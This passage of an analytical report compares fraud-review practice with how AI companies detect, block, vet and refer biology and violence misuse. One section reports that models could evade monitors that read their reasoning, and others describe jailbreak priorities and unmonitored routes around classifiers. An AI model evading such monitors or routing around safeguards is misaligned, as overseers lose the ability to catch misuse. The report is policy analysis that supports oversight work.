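Blocking creates the opposite error. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that a company never finds out whether the cases its model rejects as fraud were actually fraudulent. If it uses those rejections as training examples of fraud, the model's false positives lead to more false positives. An AI company would make the same mistake if it trained a classifier on blocked biology questions and labeled them all as coming from attackers.

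### When software may decide alone

A model's ability to rank cases well doesn't by itself justify letting it decide them without human review. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proposes that software should approve or block a group of cases only if recent random audits show an error rate below a limit. Reviewers would handle all other cases.

Audits become weaker evidence as they age. If a company's limit is a 1% error rate, about 300 audits with no errors are enough by the rule of three. Suppose the company also allows for the error rate to have risen by 0.01 percentage points a day since the audits. If the audits are 30 days old on average, the allowance is 0.3 points, so the company needs about 430 clean audits to show that the rate was below 0.7% when they were done. After 100 days, the allowance equals the whole limit, and no number of old audits is enough.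 Deng proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because past audits alone cannot rule out that every current decision is wrong.

Deng tested the method with simulated audits on three public datasets, assuming no change in error rates over time:

| Dataset | Cases software could decide | Review workload, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 84.4% | 24.1% |
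| ULB-Worldline (card payments) | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++ (cryptocurrency) | 81.3% | 43.1% |

The two percentages add up to more than 100% because reviewers also audit cases that software decides. On the cryptocurrency data, only 18.7% of cases needed a human decision, so more than half of the review work apparently went into audits. Too many audits use up the time that automation was supposed to save, but with too few, it takes longer before the software is allowed to decide cases.

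An AI company could use this approach for phishing bans, where a 1% error rate might be tolerable, but not for a weapons classifier, which would need hundreds of millions of audits.

### Matching alerts to reviewers

After a company decides which alerts need human review, it must choose who reviews each one. Suppose a senior analyst has a 95% chance of judging alert A correctly and a 90% chance with alert B, while a junior analyst's chances are 90% and 60%. Each has time for one alert. Giving A to the senior analyst, who is most accurate on it, and B to the junior analyst produces 1.55 correct decisions on average. Swapping the alerts produces 1.8, because the junior analyst is nearly as accurate as the senior analyst on A but much less accurate on B.

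Researchers at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software, built a dataset for testing such assignments. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) simulated 50 analysts reviewing synthetic bank account applications generated from real ones. They counted a missed fraud as heavily as about 19 wrongly rejected applicants. A model working alone had a weighted error score of 918. When the model rejected the most suspicious 5% of applications and sent the next most suspicious to randomly chosen analysts, the score fell by 18%, to about 750.

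Sending analysts more applications hardly helped. The cost stayed at about 750 whether they could take 20% or 50% of the applications, presumably because the extra ones were rarely fraudulent. In the mixed team, assigning each case to the analyst predicted to do best on it also worked no better than random assignment, with costs of about 765 to 790. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts were good at recognizing them. Prediction worked better when every analyst on the team had simpler habits.

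A later method from the same company did better. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) decided all the assignments in a batch of alerts together, dividing the alerts among nine simulated analysts and a model, with a limit on how many each could take. This reduced errors, weighted by their seriousness, by 8.4% on average. The method did worst in one of the two settings where a missed fraud counted as much as 88 false alarms, beating random assignment in only 56% of tests, too few to distinguish it from chance. The simulated analysts missed very few frauds in that setting, so there was little evidence of who was likely to miss one. An AI company has the same difficulty with weapons alerts, and would do better to assign them by reviewers' training in biology than by their track records.

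Assigning cases well can also make the best analysts look worse, because they get the hardest ones. The 2024 study suggests also giving everyone some random cases, to compare analysts fairly and see whether their skills have changed. Reviewers also tire during a shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) proposes sending cases to the AI when a person is too tired to judge them well, but tests this on image datasets with simulated fatigue.

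### Having reviewers there when alerts arrive

Scheduling may matter more than assignment if alerts expire. Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, handles about 5.9 billion transfers a month, and the sender's bank can't reverse one after it settles. The bank may hold a suspicious transfer for review for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens if the transfer goes through by default when the hold ends. In the simulation, 52% of alerts expired unread when analysts' shifts didn't follow the daily pattern of alerts. Matching shifts to the pattern cut this to 2% with the same total hours.

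The deadline is important because banks recover little money afterwards. In 2025, Brazil's official recovery process returned only 9% of the value of accepted fraud claims. Zeimarani and colleagues describe a case in which criminals moved R$863,000 from five victims through four layers of accounts in under five hours. An AI company can't take back a dangerous answer either. If it held suspicious answers until a person had read them, it would need biologists on duty at night and on weekends, or a rule for withholding answers that aren't reviewed in time.

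### Why banks report too much

Money laundering disguises the proceeds of crime as legitimate income. US banks must look for it and send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Investigators can't settle a case by phoning the customer, who may be the launderer. A bank can face penalties for failing to report a case, whereas an unnecessary report mostly wastes the authorities' time. Banks therefore file reports to protect themselves, a practice called defensive reporting.

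In an invented example, a report costs a bank $100 to prepare. The bank has 10 customers who each have a 50% chance of laundering money, 1,000 with a 1% chance and 100,000 with a 0.01% chance. It should file a report whenever the probability of a crime, multiplied by the expected penalty for missing it, exceeds $100.

| Expected penalty per missed case | $20,000 | $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,010 | 101,010 |
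| Real cases among them | 15 | 25 |
| Share of reports that are real | 1 in 67 | about 1 in 4,000 |
| Real cases found if police read 1,010 reports at random | 15 | 0.25 |

The higher penalty makes the bank report ten more real cases, but the police find almost none because they can't tell which reports are worth reading. If the bank passed on its probability estimates, the police could start with the same 1,010 customers and lose nothing. A useful reporting rule would therefore require the bank to rank its reports and explain the ranking. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI company facing heavy penalties for failing to refer a dangerous user to the police.

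US regulators are trying to change these incentives. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would let banks direct more resources to higher-risk areas and move away from what it calls a "check-the-box" exercise. According to K2 Integrity, a consulting firm, the proposal is in line with the Treasury Secretary's goal of explicitly letting banks "de-prioritize lower risks". Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) lists providing useful information to law enforcement among the proposal's aims, but notes that banks' programs would keep the same essential structure.

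A bank has little reason to use its permission to neglect low risks if it still expects punishment for each case it misses. The proposal partly addresses this. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reads it as a signal that regulators should concentrate on significant or systemic failures instead of minor technical ones. Bank regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before taking certain actions. In the example above, such changes would work by lowering the expected penalty for an isolated miss. The accounting firm BDO (2026) still described the rule as a proposal in mid-2026, so there was no evidence yet of what banks would do under it. Banks may keep filing as before, since a customer they rated as low-risk could still be involved in something serious.

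### Terrorist financing

Terrorist financing is the closest parallel in banking to catastrophic misuse of AI. It is rare, and the sums can be tiny compared with the harm. The September 11 attacks cost an estimated $400,000 to $500,000, and an attack with a knife or a car costs almost nothing. A launderer has to explain where money came from, but money for an attack may come from wages or donations, so the person financing it may only need to hide its purpose.

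Rules based on amount miss small transfers that finance attacks. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, but a plotter could receive ten transfers of $800 without any of them reaching that threshold. Ranking transfers by the probability that they finance an attack, multiplied by their amount, misses them too. If that probability is 1 in 100,000 for an $800 transfer, the product is less than one cent, and the transfer falls to the bottom of the queue.

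The result changes if the bank multiplies the 1 in 100,000 probability by the harm. Suppose the attack would kill 20 people and one plot in ten succeeds. At $8.75 million per life, the value used earlier for pandemic deaths, the transfer's expected harm is $175, the same as purchase C in the card example. But the bank can rarely defend an estimate like 1 in 100,000, because it has so few confirmed cases to learn from. It might never confirm one case of terrorist financing, while a card-fraud team confirms dozens of frauds a day.

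Information from outside the transaction is more useful in such cases. A transfer of $800 looks ordinary until the police name the recipient or another bank reports the account. Pix has a shared fraud system that lets the sender's bank see, before a transfer, the age of the receiving account, its recent activity and any fraud markers that other institutions have registered. An AI company might get similar information from the police, other AI companies or a supplier of laboratory equipment.

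Shared warnings can also spread a mistake to every institution that relies on them. A Pix fraud marker lasts five years. In September 2026, Brazil's central bank changed the rules to let users contest a marker and get a decision within seven days. A wrong warning about terrorism or biological weapons could do far more damage to someone's life than a wrong fraud marker.

### What does not carry over from fraud

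Fraud teams can measure their losses in money. The average accepted fraud claim on Pix was R$1,975, and a thief with a stolen card can't spend more than the card allows. A team that misjudges its priorities for a month loses a limited amount, which the company can compare with the cost of hiring more investigators. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues suggest that companies use their results to make this comparison, since checking more cards also gives the model more to learn from.

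Victims also report fraud, often within weeks. If a card company stops checking small purchases and thieves start making them, customers will complain and the company will see the change in its fraud labels, though late. An AI company may hear nothing about catastrophic misuse until an attack, so it can't judge a new way of ranking cases for review by whether losses stay low for a few months.

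## How do AI companies divide the work today?

AI companies leave most requests about biology to software, which blocks dangerous answers or passes the request to a weaker model. People test that software, investigate suspicious accounts and decide who may use a less restricted model. Anthropic has explained its safeguards most fully, and The Next Web writes that no rival has published anything comparable.

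### What Anthropic's classifiers do

When Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, real-time classifiers on its more capable models blocked help with making known chemical or biological weapons. Its less capable models had no such classifiers, even though one, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a major commercial product. For those models, Anthropic relied on training them to refuse, enforcing its usage policy and reports from users. It judged that these models would add little risk even if an attacker had full access to them.

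Blocking takes no reviewer time, but it takes computing power. Sharma and colleagues reported that Anthropic's original classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. For a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models, that would add $237 million, enough to pay about 1,600 reviewers $150,000 each. The later design from Cunningham and colleagues needs one-fortieth of the computing required to run a full classifier on every exchange.

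People mostly work on testing the classifiers. Anthropic pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works on many harmful questions. More than 100 researchers take part in an average month. They try to get answers to eight harmful biology questions, and software checks whether the answers are informative enough to count. Anthropic also hires firms to search hidden parts of the internet for jailbreaks and leaked access keys.

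A small expert team may find more than this open contest does. thezvi concludes from the August 2026 Risk Report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has been much better than Anthropic's other sources at finding new jailbreaks.

### Which jailbreaks matter most

Anthropic prioritizes jailbreaks that could help someone through a project lasting months. These jailbreaks keep working from one question to the next, and the model's answers stay as detailed and correct as usual.

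Suppose an attacker needs 40 answers. If a trick works on 90% of questions, and each success is independent, the chance of getting all 40 is 0.9<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.5%. If it works on 99%, the chance is about 67%. These figures exaggerate the protection, because an attacker can rephrase a question that failed or look for the answer elsewhere. The priority is also wrong when an attacker needs only one answer.

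Anthropic had expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February, it knew of none in more than six months, though it had taken longer than it hoped to fix jailbreaks researchers reported privately. It said it would consider any outage that let harmful answers through worse than a period with such a jailbreak. For eleven months, some contractors' conversations ran without classifiers, which by that standard was worse than if those contractors had had a universal jailbreak.

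### Why Anthropic cut back on later monitoring

Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards plan included offline monitoring, which means searching past conversations for misuse. An offline classifier can be slower and more accurate than one that has to decide while the user waits. But by February 2026, Anthropic had cut back this work, which it judged not "actionable enough to prioritize".

That decision is reasonable if the search mainly finds jailbreaks that paid researchers would report anyway. But a later search can also identify someone who has already received dangerous help, or reveal that a classifier isn't running. Anthropic separately checked for missing protection by regularly sending identical test prompts through its own service and Amazon's and Google's clouds to confirm that all three blocked the same content. But The Next Web reports that Anthropic had not considered its contractor platforms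 a source of risk.

thezvi suspects that people who claim to have got past the classifiers have often found a route where the classifiers don't run. If so, some of the effort that goes into finding jailbreaks would be better spent on listing every route to the model and testing each one.

The August 2026 Risk Report changed Anthropic's risk assessment more than its monitoring arrangements. Anthropic raised its rating of the biological and chemical risk its models posed in February from very low to low. It also narrowed its threshold for novel weapons, from AI that can "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. They might therefore have met the old one. According to thezvi, the discussion of classifiers mostly repeats earlier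 reports. Neither thezvi nor The Next Web mentions a return to offline monitoring for biology.

### Why people investigated particular biology cases

Anthropic's investigators look for people and projects more than for jailbreaks. WDBO reports that the misuse Anthropic found between December 2025 and August 2026 included requests from unnamed users for help with research that could have led to biological weapons.

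In the May 2026 case mentioned earlier, a classifier had already blocked every exchange. Anthropic's staff investigated anyway because the content of the request and the user's institution were worrying together. Either alone could be innocent, since vaccine researchers ask about dangerous viruses and people at a suspect institution also ask for help with routine work such as spreadsheets.

In the worked example, an alert from the weapons classifier has about a 1 in 10,500 chance of being real. If people making real attempts were 50 times as likely as other flagged users to belong to such an institution, knowing the institution would raise the chance to about 1 in 210. That would justify an investigation, though the user would still most likely be harmless. Honest scientists at the same institution would also get more scrutiny than their colleagues elsewhere.

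Anthropic used a similar combination in a case involving conventional weapons. A user in China was building software for jamming radar and suppressing air defenses. Anthropic linked the user to Chinese military research institutions by combining flagged content with account data.

The classifiers had let some of the biological work through by design. Anthropic's tests suggested that its 2025 models were far from able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so the company aimed its safeguards mainly at stopping novices from recreating known weapons. In February 2026, its classifiers still didn't cover everything that might contribute to a novel weapon, partly because broader coverage could obstruct useful medical research. A classifier raises no alert about work it is designed to permit, so investigators need another way to find the few worrying projects.

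Searching for stated bad intentions would often find the wrong people. Anthropic argues that people who are openly malicious are often unsophisticated. Skilled actors know that the same experiment can help make a vaccine or a weapon. They can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out.

Righetti's estimates show how this affects the ranking of cases. Suppose one alert comes from a trained biologist with a 1% chance of planning an attack, and another from an openly malicious person with no scientific training and a 50% chance. Without AI help, the biologist's attempt would succeed 2.6% of the time and the untrained person's 0.005% of the time. The expected harm from the biologist is about ten times that from the untrained person, or about twice if both have an AI coach. The openly malicious person may still need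 a faster response, because they may be able to buy a gun even if they can't make a virus.

Anthropic also ran a 30-day sweep that found about 35 research efforts. If an investigator needed a week to understand each one, a month's findings would occupy about eight people. That workload is manageable, unlike the 100,000 daily alerts in the worked example. The count doesn't show how many of the efforts were dangerous or how many similar ones the sweep missed. But it does suggest that searching past conversations can be useful for finding projects, even though Anthropic had found too little use for its earlier search for jailbreaks.

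Investigations can also reduce the work people have to do later. After investigating cases involving missiles, drones and other conventional weapons, Anthropic added classifiers to detect and block traffic about weapons development and high-yield explosives.

### Blocking almost all biology

Anthropic blocked much more when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its tests indicated that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give an attacker significant uplift. Its treatment of biology on its strongest generally available model changed quickly during the year:

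| 2026 | Model | What happened to biology requests |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Classifiers blocked help with known weapons |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | Classifiers sent almost all biology requests to a weaker model |
| August | Claude Fable 5 | Most everyday health and education questions got through, but virology, toxicology and molecular design did not |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Professional research still went to a weaker model, and a first few scientists had vetted access to Claude Mythos 5.1 |

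When a request triggers the classifier, an Opus model, which is less capable in biology, answers it instead. This inconveniences an innocent user less than a refusal would, so Anthropic can set the classifier to act on weak evidence. The switch also needs no human decision. But pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that the company was rerouting questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

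Anthropic says it expected many wrongful blocks and accepted them because wrongly allowing a request could be catastrophic. The alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months. During the summer, its staff rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, created new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model.

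If the old classifier had rerouted 1,000 requests in such a test, the new one would reroute about 150. Anthropic therefore now considers roughly 850 of those requests safe enough to answer, unless the new classifier also misses dangerous requests that the old one caught. The company says it checked that harmful and dual-use research would still generally trigger the new classifier.

The improvement probably did little for working biologists. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the same 85% reduction applied to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Anthropic still intended to reroute professional research, so a virologist who was blocked in June could easily have been blocked just as often in September.

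Average rates of wrongful blocking don't show this difference between users. Cunningham and colleagues reported that their classifiers flagged only 0.05% of queries to an earlier model. If biologists sent one query in every 1,000 and all the flags fell on them, half of their queries would be flagged. The flags are presumably less concentrated than that, but a company can't assess how much wrongful blocking affects specialists without measuring the rate for them separately.

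### OpenAI's monitor and its rules for developers

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a two-stage biology monitor. A fast classifier checks whether an exchange concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model classifies the kind of risk the answer poses and determines whether the user may see it. Like the filters described earlier, each stage can miss some dangerous answers.

A model's written reasoning can also help monitors detect misuse, but it may be becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of that class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests where OpenAI instructed them to do so. The tests were about the model's own conduct, but a user could in principle give a similar instruction.

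Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' products, where OpenAI may not know who is typing. Suppose a tutoring company has 20,000 students, and one of them keeps asking for dangerous biological information. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If the company's requests repeatedly reach a high risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue for a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the company's access to the model, and all 20,000 students lose access too.

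The tutoring company can avoid this by sending a safety identifier with each request, a code that stays the same for each student without revealing who the student is. OpenAI can then block only that student. It may first hold back an answer while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident that the student broke the rules, it blocks the identifier completely.

OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier, so a biology student it wrongly blocked would stay blocked unless the tutoring company issued the student a new one. But issuing new identifiers freely would defeat the purpose of blocking, and OpenAI also expects developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Developers don't have to send identifiers, so in some products the only effective penalty still applies to every user.

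OpenAI mentions no human reviewer of its own in this procedure. It sends its notices to the developer, and the week's notice gives the developer's staff time to look into the student's account. The notice does not stop a user who needs only one answer and gets it before any classifier flags them.

### Checking people instead of messages

Classifiers can't reliably tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker who writes like one. With vetted access, a company checks a person's identity and work in advance, then loosens the restrictions for that person. Reviewers spend their time on applications instead of thousands of separate alerts.

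Suppose 10,000 biologists each raise five alerts every working day. At ten minutes an alert, reading them all would take about 8,300 hours a day. Vetting each biologist for two hours would take 20,000 hours, less than the time needed to read three days of alerts. The two hours and the five alerts are assumptions, but even if vetting took several days per person, it would still save time over a year.

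Since November 2025, Anthropic has vetted a large organization's security as a whole but granted exemptions only to the employees who need them. It also considers whether the organization's activities, or its plans for Claude, could substantially increase the risk of harm. After approval, Anthropic monitors how exempt customers use the model and looks for leaked access keys.

For some users, a government has already done the vetting. Anthropic offers a version of Claude without the biology classifiers to people with a Secret or Top Secret clearance on isolated US government networks. Millions of people hold such clearances, though far fewer would need the service. Clearance holders undergo continuing checks, but officials grant clearances to protect secrets rather than to identify people who might misuse an AI model for virology.

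The role of vetting is especially clear with Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Security specialists can apply for access through a Cyber Verification Program and biologists through a Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. OpenAI also has a special access program for the life sciences.

Vetting can also fail. An approved scientist can become dangerous later, or an attacker can steal a colleague's key. A weak check, like the screening of many of Anthropic's contractors, can approve the wrong person. A user's account of their work is also poor evidence. Anthropic describes someone who claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defense sector while drafting an anti-torpedo specification for the Chinese navy.

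### What vetted access costs the people left out

In late August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that researchers in biology and chemistry would be limited to Opus models for the time being. It offered grants of up to $50,000 in credits for scientific projects, but a grant didn't give biologists access to the stronger model. By then, the life sciences program had enrolled its first participants.

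At first, only certain US organizations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to include more American and foreign partners. Government decisions have also affected access directly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists an earlier announcement that export controls on Mythos 5 had ended and that some US organizations had access again. A biologist abroad may therefore lack access to the model for reasons unrelated to anything a company's reviewers could check.

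One test suggests how much excluded scientists lose. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 biological targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. At those rates, a laboratory that needs five working designs would have to test about ten with Mythos 5.1, instead of 33 to 50. This comparison may overstate the loss, because excluded laboratories can still use Opus models, which might also beat the typical rate.

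Security researchers have gained more from recent changes. Anthropic says its cybersecurity safeguards intervene about 60% less often per session in its coding tool with Fable 5.1. But part of this drop comes from a rule change that lets users search for software vulnerabilities, so it doesn't mean the classifier makes 60% fewer mistakes on the same requests. Professional defenders also do penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system), write working exploits and scan compiled programs, but Fable 5.1 still sends requests for these to Opus models.

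Security teams can now apply for advanced capabilities on several Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models. A large firm can probably assign someone to handle an application more easily than a volunteer who maintains free software in the evenings can find time for one. If that volunteer doesn't apply, or waits months for an answer, the software stays less well protected even though nobody has misused anything. To measure the downsides of vetting, a company would have to count the people who never applied as well as those it rejected.

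### Leaving review to customers

Anthropic is also moving some human review out of the company. It planned to introduce a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases from the fall of 2026. Under this system, business customers keep their conversations in cloud storage that they control. Anthropic says it can still detect and respond to misuse, but by default the customer's staff do any human review.

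Customers have some advantages as reviewers. A drug company knows which of its chemists is working on a toxin and can ask them about it directly. Fewer strangers also read private work when the customer reviews it. But the customer's reviewer sees only that company's accounts. Anthropic's investigators have connected users through shared proxies and related accounts, as with the Russian group that had nine accounts, which would be harder if each customer held its own records.

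A customer may also hesitate to report a valued employee or admit to a security failure. And if the owner of a small company is planning an attack, leaving the review to the company is useless. Anthropic could reduce these problems by keeping the right to review the most serious alerts itself. The word "default" suggests that Anthropic allows exceptions, though its announcement doesn't specify them.

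Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic keeps none of their conversations for later review, so it has to rely almost entirely on real-time classifiers to detect misuse.

### Google and models that anyone can download

Google's 2025 rules for developers who used its Gemini models resembled OpenAI's. Software scanned prompts and answers for violations, and authorized Google staff could examine a project, usually only after the software had flagged it repeatedly. Google could then contact the developer, limit or suspend the project's use, or close the account. It kept the relevant data for 55 days to support these checks.

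When people run a model on their own computers, its developer can't see what they ask, so it has no alerts to review and no accounts to ban. OpenAI released models that can be run this way, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. The company did its safety work before releasing them, removing some dangerous material from the training data and testing how harmful the larger model could become if someone deliberately retrained it.

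Removing training data offers limited protection. Anthropic has removed some of Claude's training data, but considers it plausible that a sophisticated attacker with a copy of the model could undo the removal by further training. An attacker already has a copy if the model is downloadable.

Downloadable models also limit what other companies can see. The Chinese user who built the software for jamming radar ran a second model on an internal network alongside Claude and connected the software to it. Anthropic's investigators could read the conversations with Claude but not those with the other model. An account that looks harmless or becomes inactive may belong to someone who has moved the sensitive part of a project elsewhere.

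### What companies do not publish

No AI company publishes how many hours its reviewers spend on each type of harm. Outsiders therefore can't check whether biology gets 1% of review time or 30%, or whether a company moved reviewers away from fraud after its models became better at biology. They also can't see how many blocked biology requests get human review, how long those requests wait for it, or how many turn out to be serious.

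Anthropic gave rough numbers of vetted-access exemptions in February, but a useful account would also include how many people applied, how many it rejected, how long applicants waited and which countries they came from. The most useful missing figure on wrongful blocks is their rate among working biologists and security specialists. The reductions of 85% and 60% show only that the classifiers now intervene less than before.

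Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. An attacker could exploit precise information about which alerts go unread or what evidence an applicant has to show. Anthropic removed parts of its February report for public safety, including passages about its vetting process and assessment criteria. Publishing yearly totals is much less risky. For example, a total of 12,000 reviewer hours spent on biology last year would hardly help anyone get past a classifier, but it would let outsiders compare a company's priorities with the risks it describes.

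## What happens after a reviewer confirms a dangerous case?

Once a reviewer decides that a user may be dangerous, someone at the company has to choose whether to ban the account, tell the police, do both, or keep watching. A wrong choice can waste all the work of finding the case. The best-documented example is an account that OpenAI banned in 2025.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary (2026) wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. They had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to make a referral.

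About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The Standard reports that some of them saw signs of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to contact the authorities. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

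On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five students aged 11 to 13 at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Once her name was public, the company discovered that she had got around the ban with a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

O'Leary wrote that reviewers in June had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. The company had since made its criteria more flexible and would have referred the account under the new ones. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds its automated systems use. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that chief executive Sam Altman apologized in April for not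 alerting the police.

In a letter sent 16 days after the attack, O'Leary dated the new criteria to "several months ago", and OpenAI did not give an exact date when asked, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If the change came before the attack, as her wording suggests, OpenAI could have checked its recent bans for violence against the new criteria and referred this account to police before the attack.

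In March, the minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, and Altman told him that reassessments were under way (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Rereading 100,000 flagged conversations at ten minutes each would take about 11 reviewers a year. A company that changes its criteria could start with the few cases its staff had already considered referring.

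### What OpenAI knew at the time

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The claim may be true, but it relies on hindsight. In June 2025, nobody at OpenAI knew that this user would kill people, and most people who write about shootings never carry one out. After a call, the police would still have had to identify her, find legal grounds to act, and keep her away from guns for nearly eight months.

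The employees, however, raised their concern before anyone died, so it doesn't depend on hindsight. How much weight it deserves depends on how often staff had such debates, a figure OpenAI hasn't published. If they argued over one account a month, this one stood out, but if they argued over ten a day, it may have looked ordinary.

The content of the messages is also in dispute. According to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), Mother Jones reported, without disclosing its sources, that OpenAI closed the first account because the user had asked about mass killing at a famous real shopping mall. If so, she had named a target, though not the one she attacked. Warning the mall would not have protected the place she attacked, but a police visit to her home might have helped.

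Outsiders can't easily check any of this. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI is challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents. The RCMP has said every company it asked for information complied.

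OpenAI's leaders may have been right that the attack was not imminent in June, since it came nearly eight months later. Requiring imminence protects people from police visits over idle talk, but it also excludes plans that develop slowly. This is a bigger problem for biological weapons, because Anthropic expects a non-expert to need weeks or months of help, and by the time an attack is imminent, the attacker may no longer need the chatbot.

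### Users who asked about poisons and biological weapons

OpenAI made a similar choice about the hundreds of users who asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons in summer 2025. It banned them but did not notify the authorities. *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes the Wall Street Journal's July 2026 investigation, which drew on current and former employees of AI companies and outside experts. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

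OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons and that it refers such cases when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. It also said it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information.

The experts assessed how dangerous the answers were, but not what the users intended. A novelist and a poisoner could have received the same answer, so OpenAI could reasonably have decided not to report every user. It would be much harder to defend closing the accounts without looking for signs of intent, such as a named victim or an attempt to buy materials. Pearl's account does not describe how closely anyone looked for such signs.

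A referral is also more justified if the model's answers were accurate. Banning the user doesn't take back working instructions, so only someone outside the company can still intervene. A company should therefore require less evidence of a user's intent before making a referral if the user received dangerous help than if they asked for it and got nothing.

### How many cases companies refer

OpenAI reported users to the authorities more than 200 times from July to September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). That is a little over two reports a day, or about one for every 4.5 million users. The company did not disclose figures for earlier quarters, the countries involved, or the number of arrests (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

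The total number of referrals can't be judged without the number of cases reviewed. If staff investigated 400 people in depth, they referred half of them, which might mean that they reported too readily or that earlier reviewers had sent them only strong cases. If staff investigated 20,000, they referred 1%, and the other 19,800 might include several people like Van Rootselaar. A company would also have to find out how many referrals the police considered justified, and whether anyone it decided not to refer later attacked someone.

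OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots, and links to two news stories as support. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man left custody on August 13 after 54 days, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The dates imply an arrest around June 20, so this referral probably isn't one of the 200 from the third quarter. The other story is about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

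OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, but has not committed to publishing specific figures. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the October announcement also omits how many accounts the company banned or paused over violence.

Anthropic has not published the total number of users it has referred to law enforcement. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two referrals, based on news coverage. On a Friday in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. He said he had been joking, and as of September 4 the police had not arrested him. About six weeks later, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude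 that she would shoot up a sheriff's office and, the next night, that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and Anthropic reported her. Deputies arrested her. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary, and she now faces a felony charge.

The delay in San Francisco is worrying because, if the threat had been real, the man would have had more than three days to act before the police heard of it. A weekend may explain part of the delay. The victim was also the company's own chief executive, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats threats against strangers. Brinsa mainly criticizes Anthropic's policies for describing what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or what level of risk triggers a report.

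### When is a referral worthwhile?

A company can compare the expected benefit of a report with its expected cost. Let p be the probability that the user is dangerous, B the benefit of reporting a dangerous user, and C the cost of reporting a harmless one. The company should refer the user when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C)

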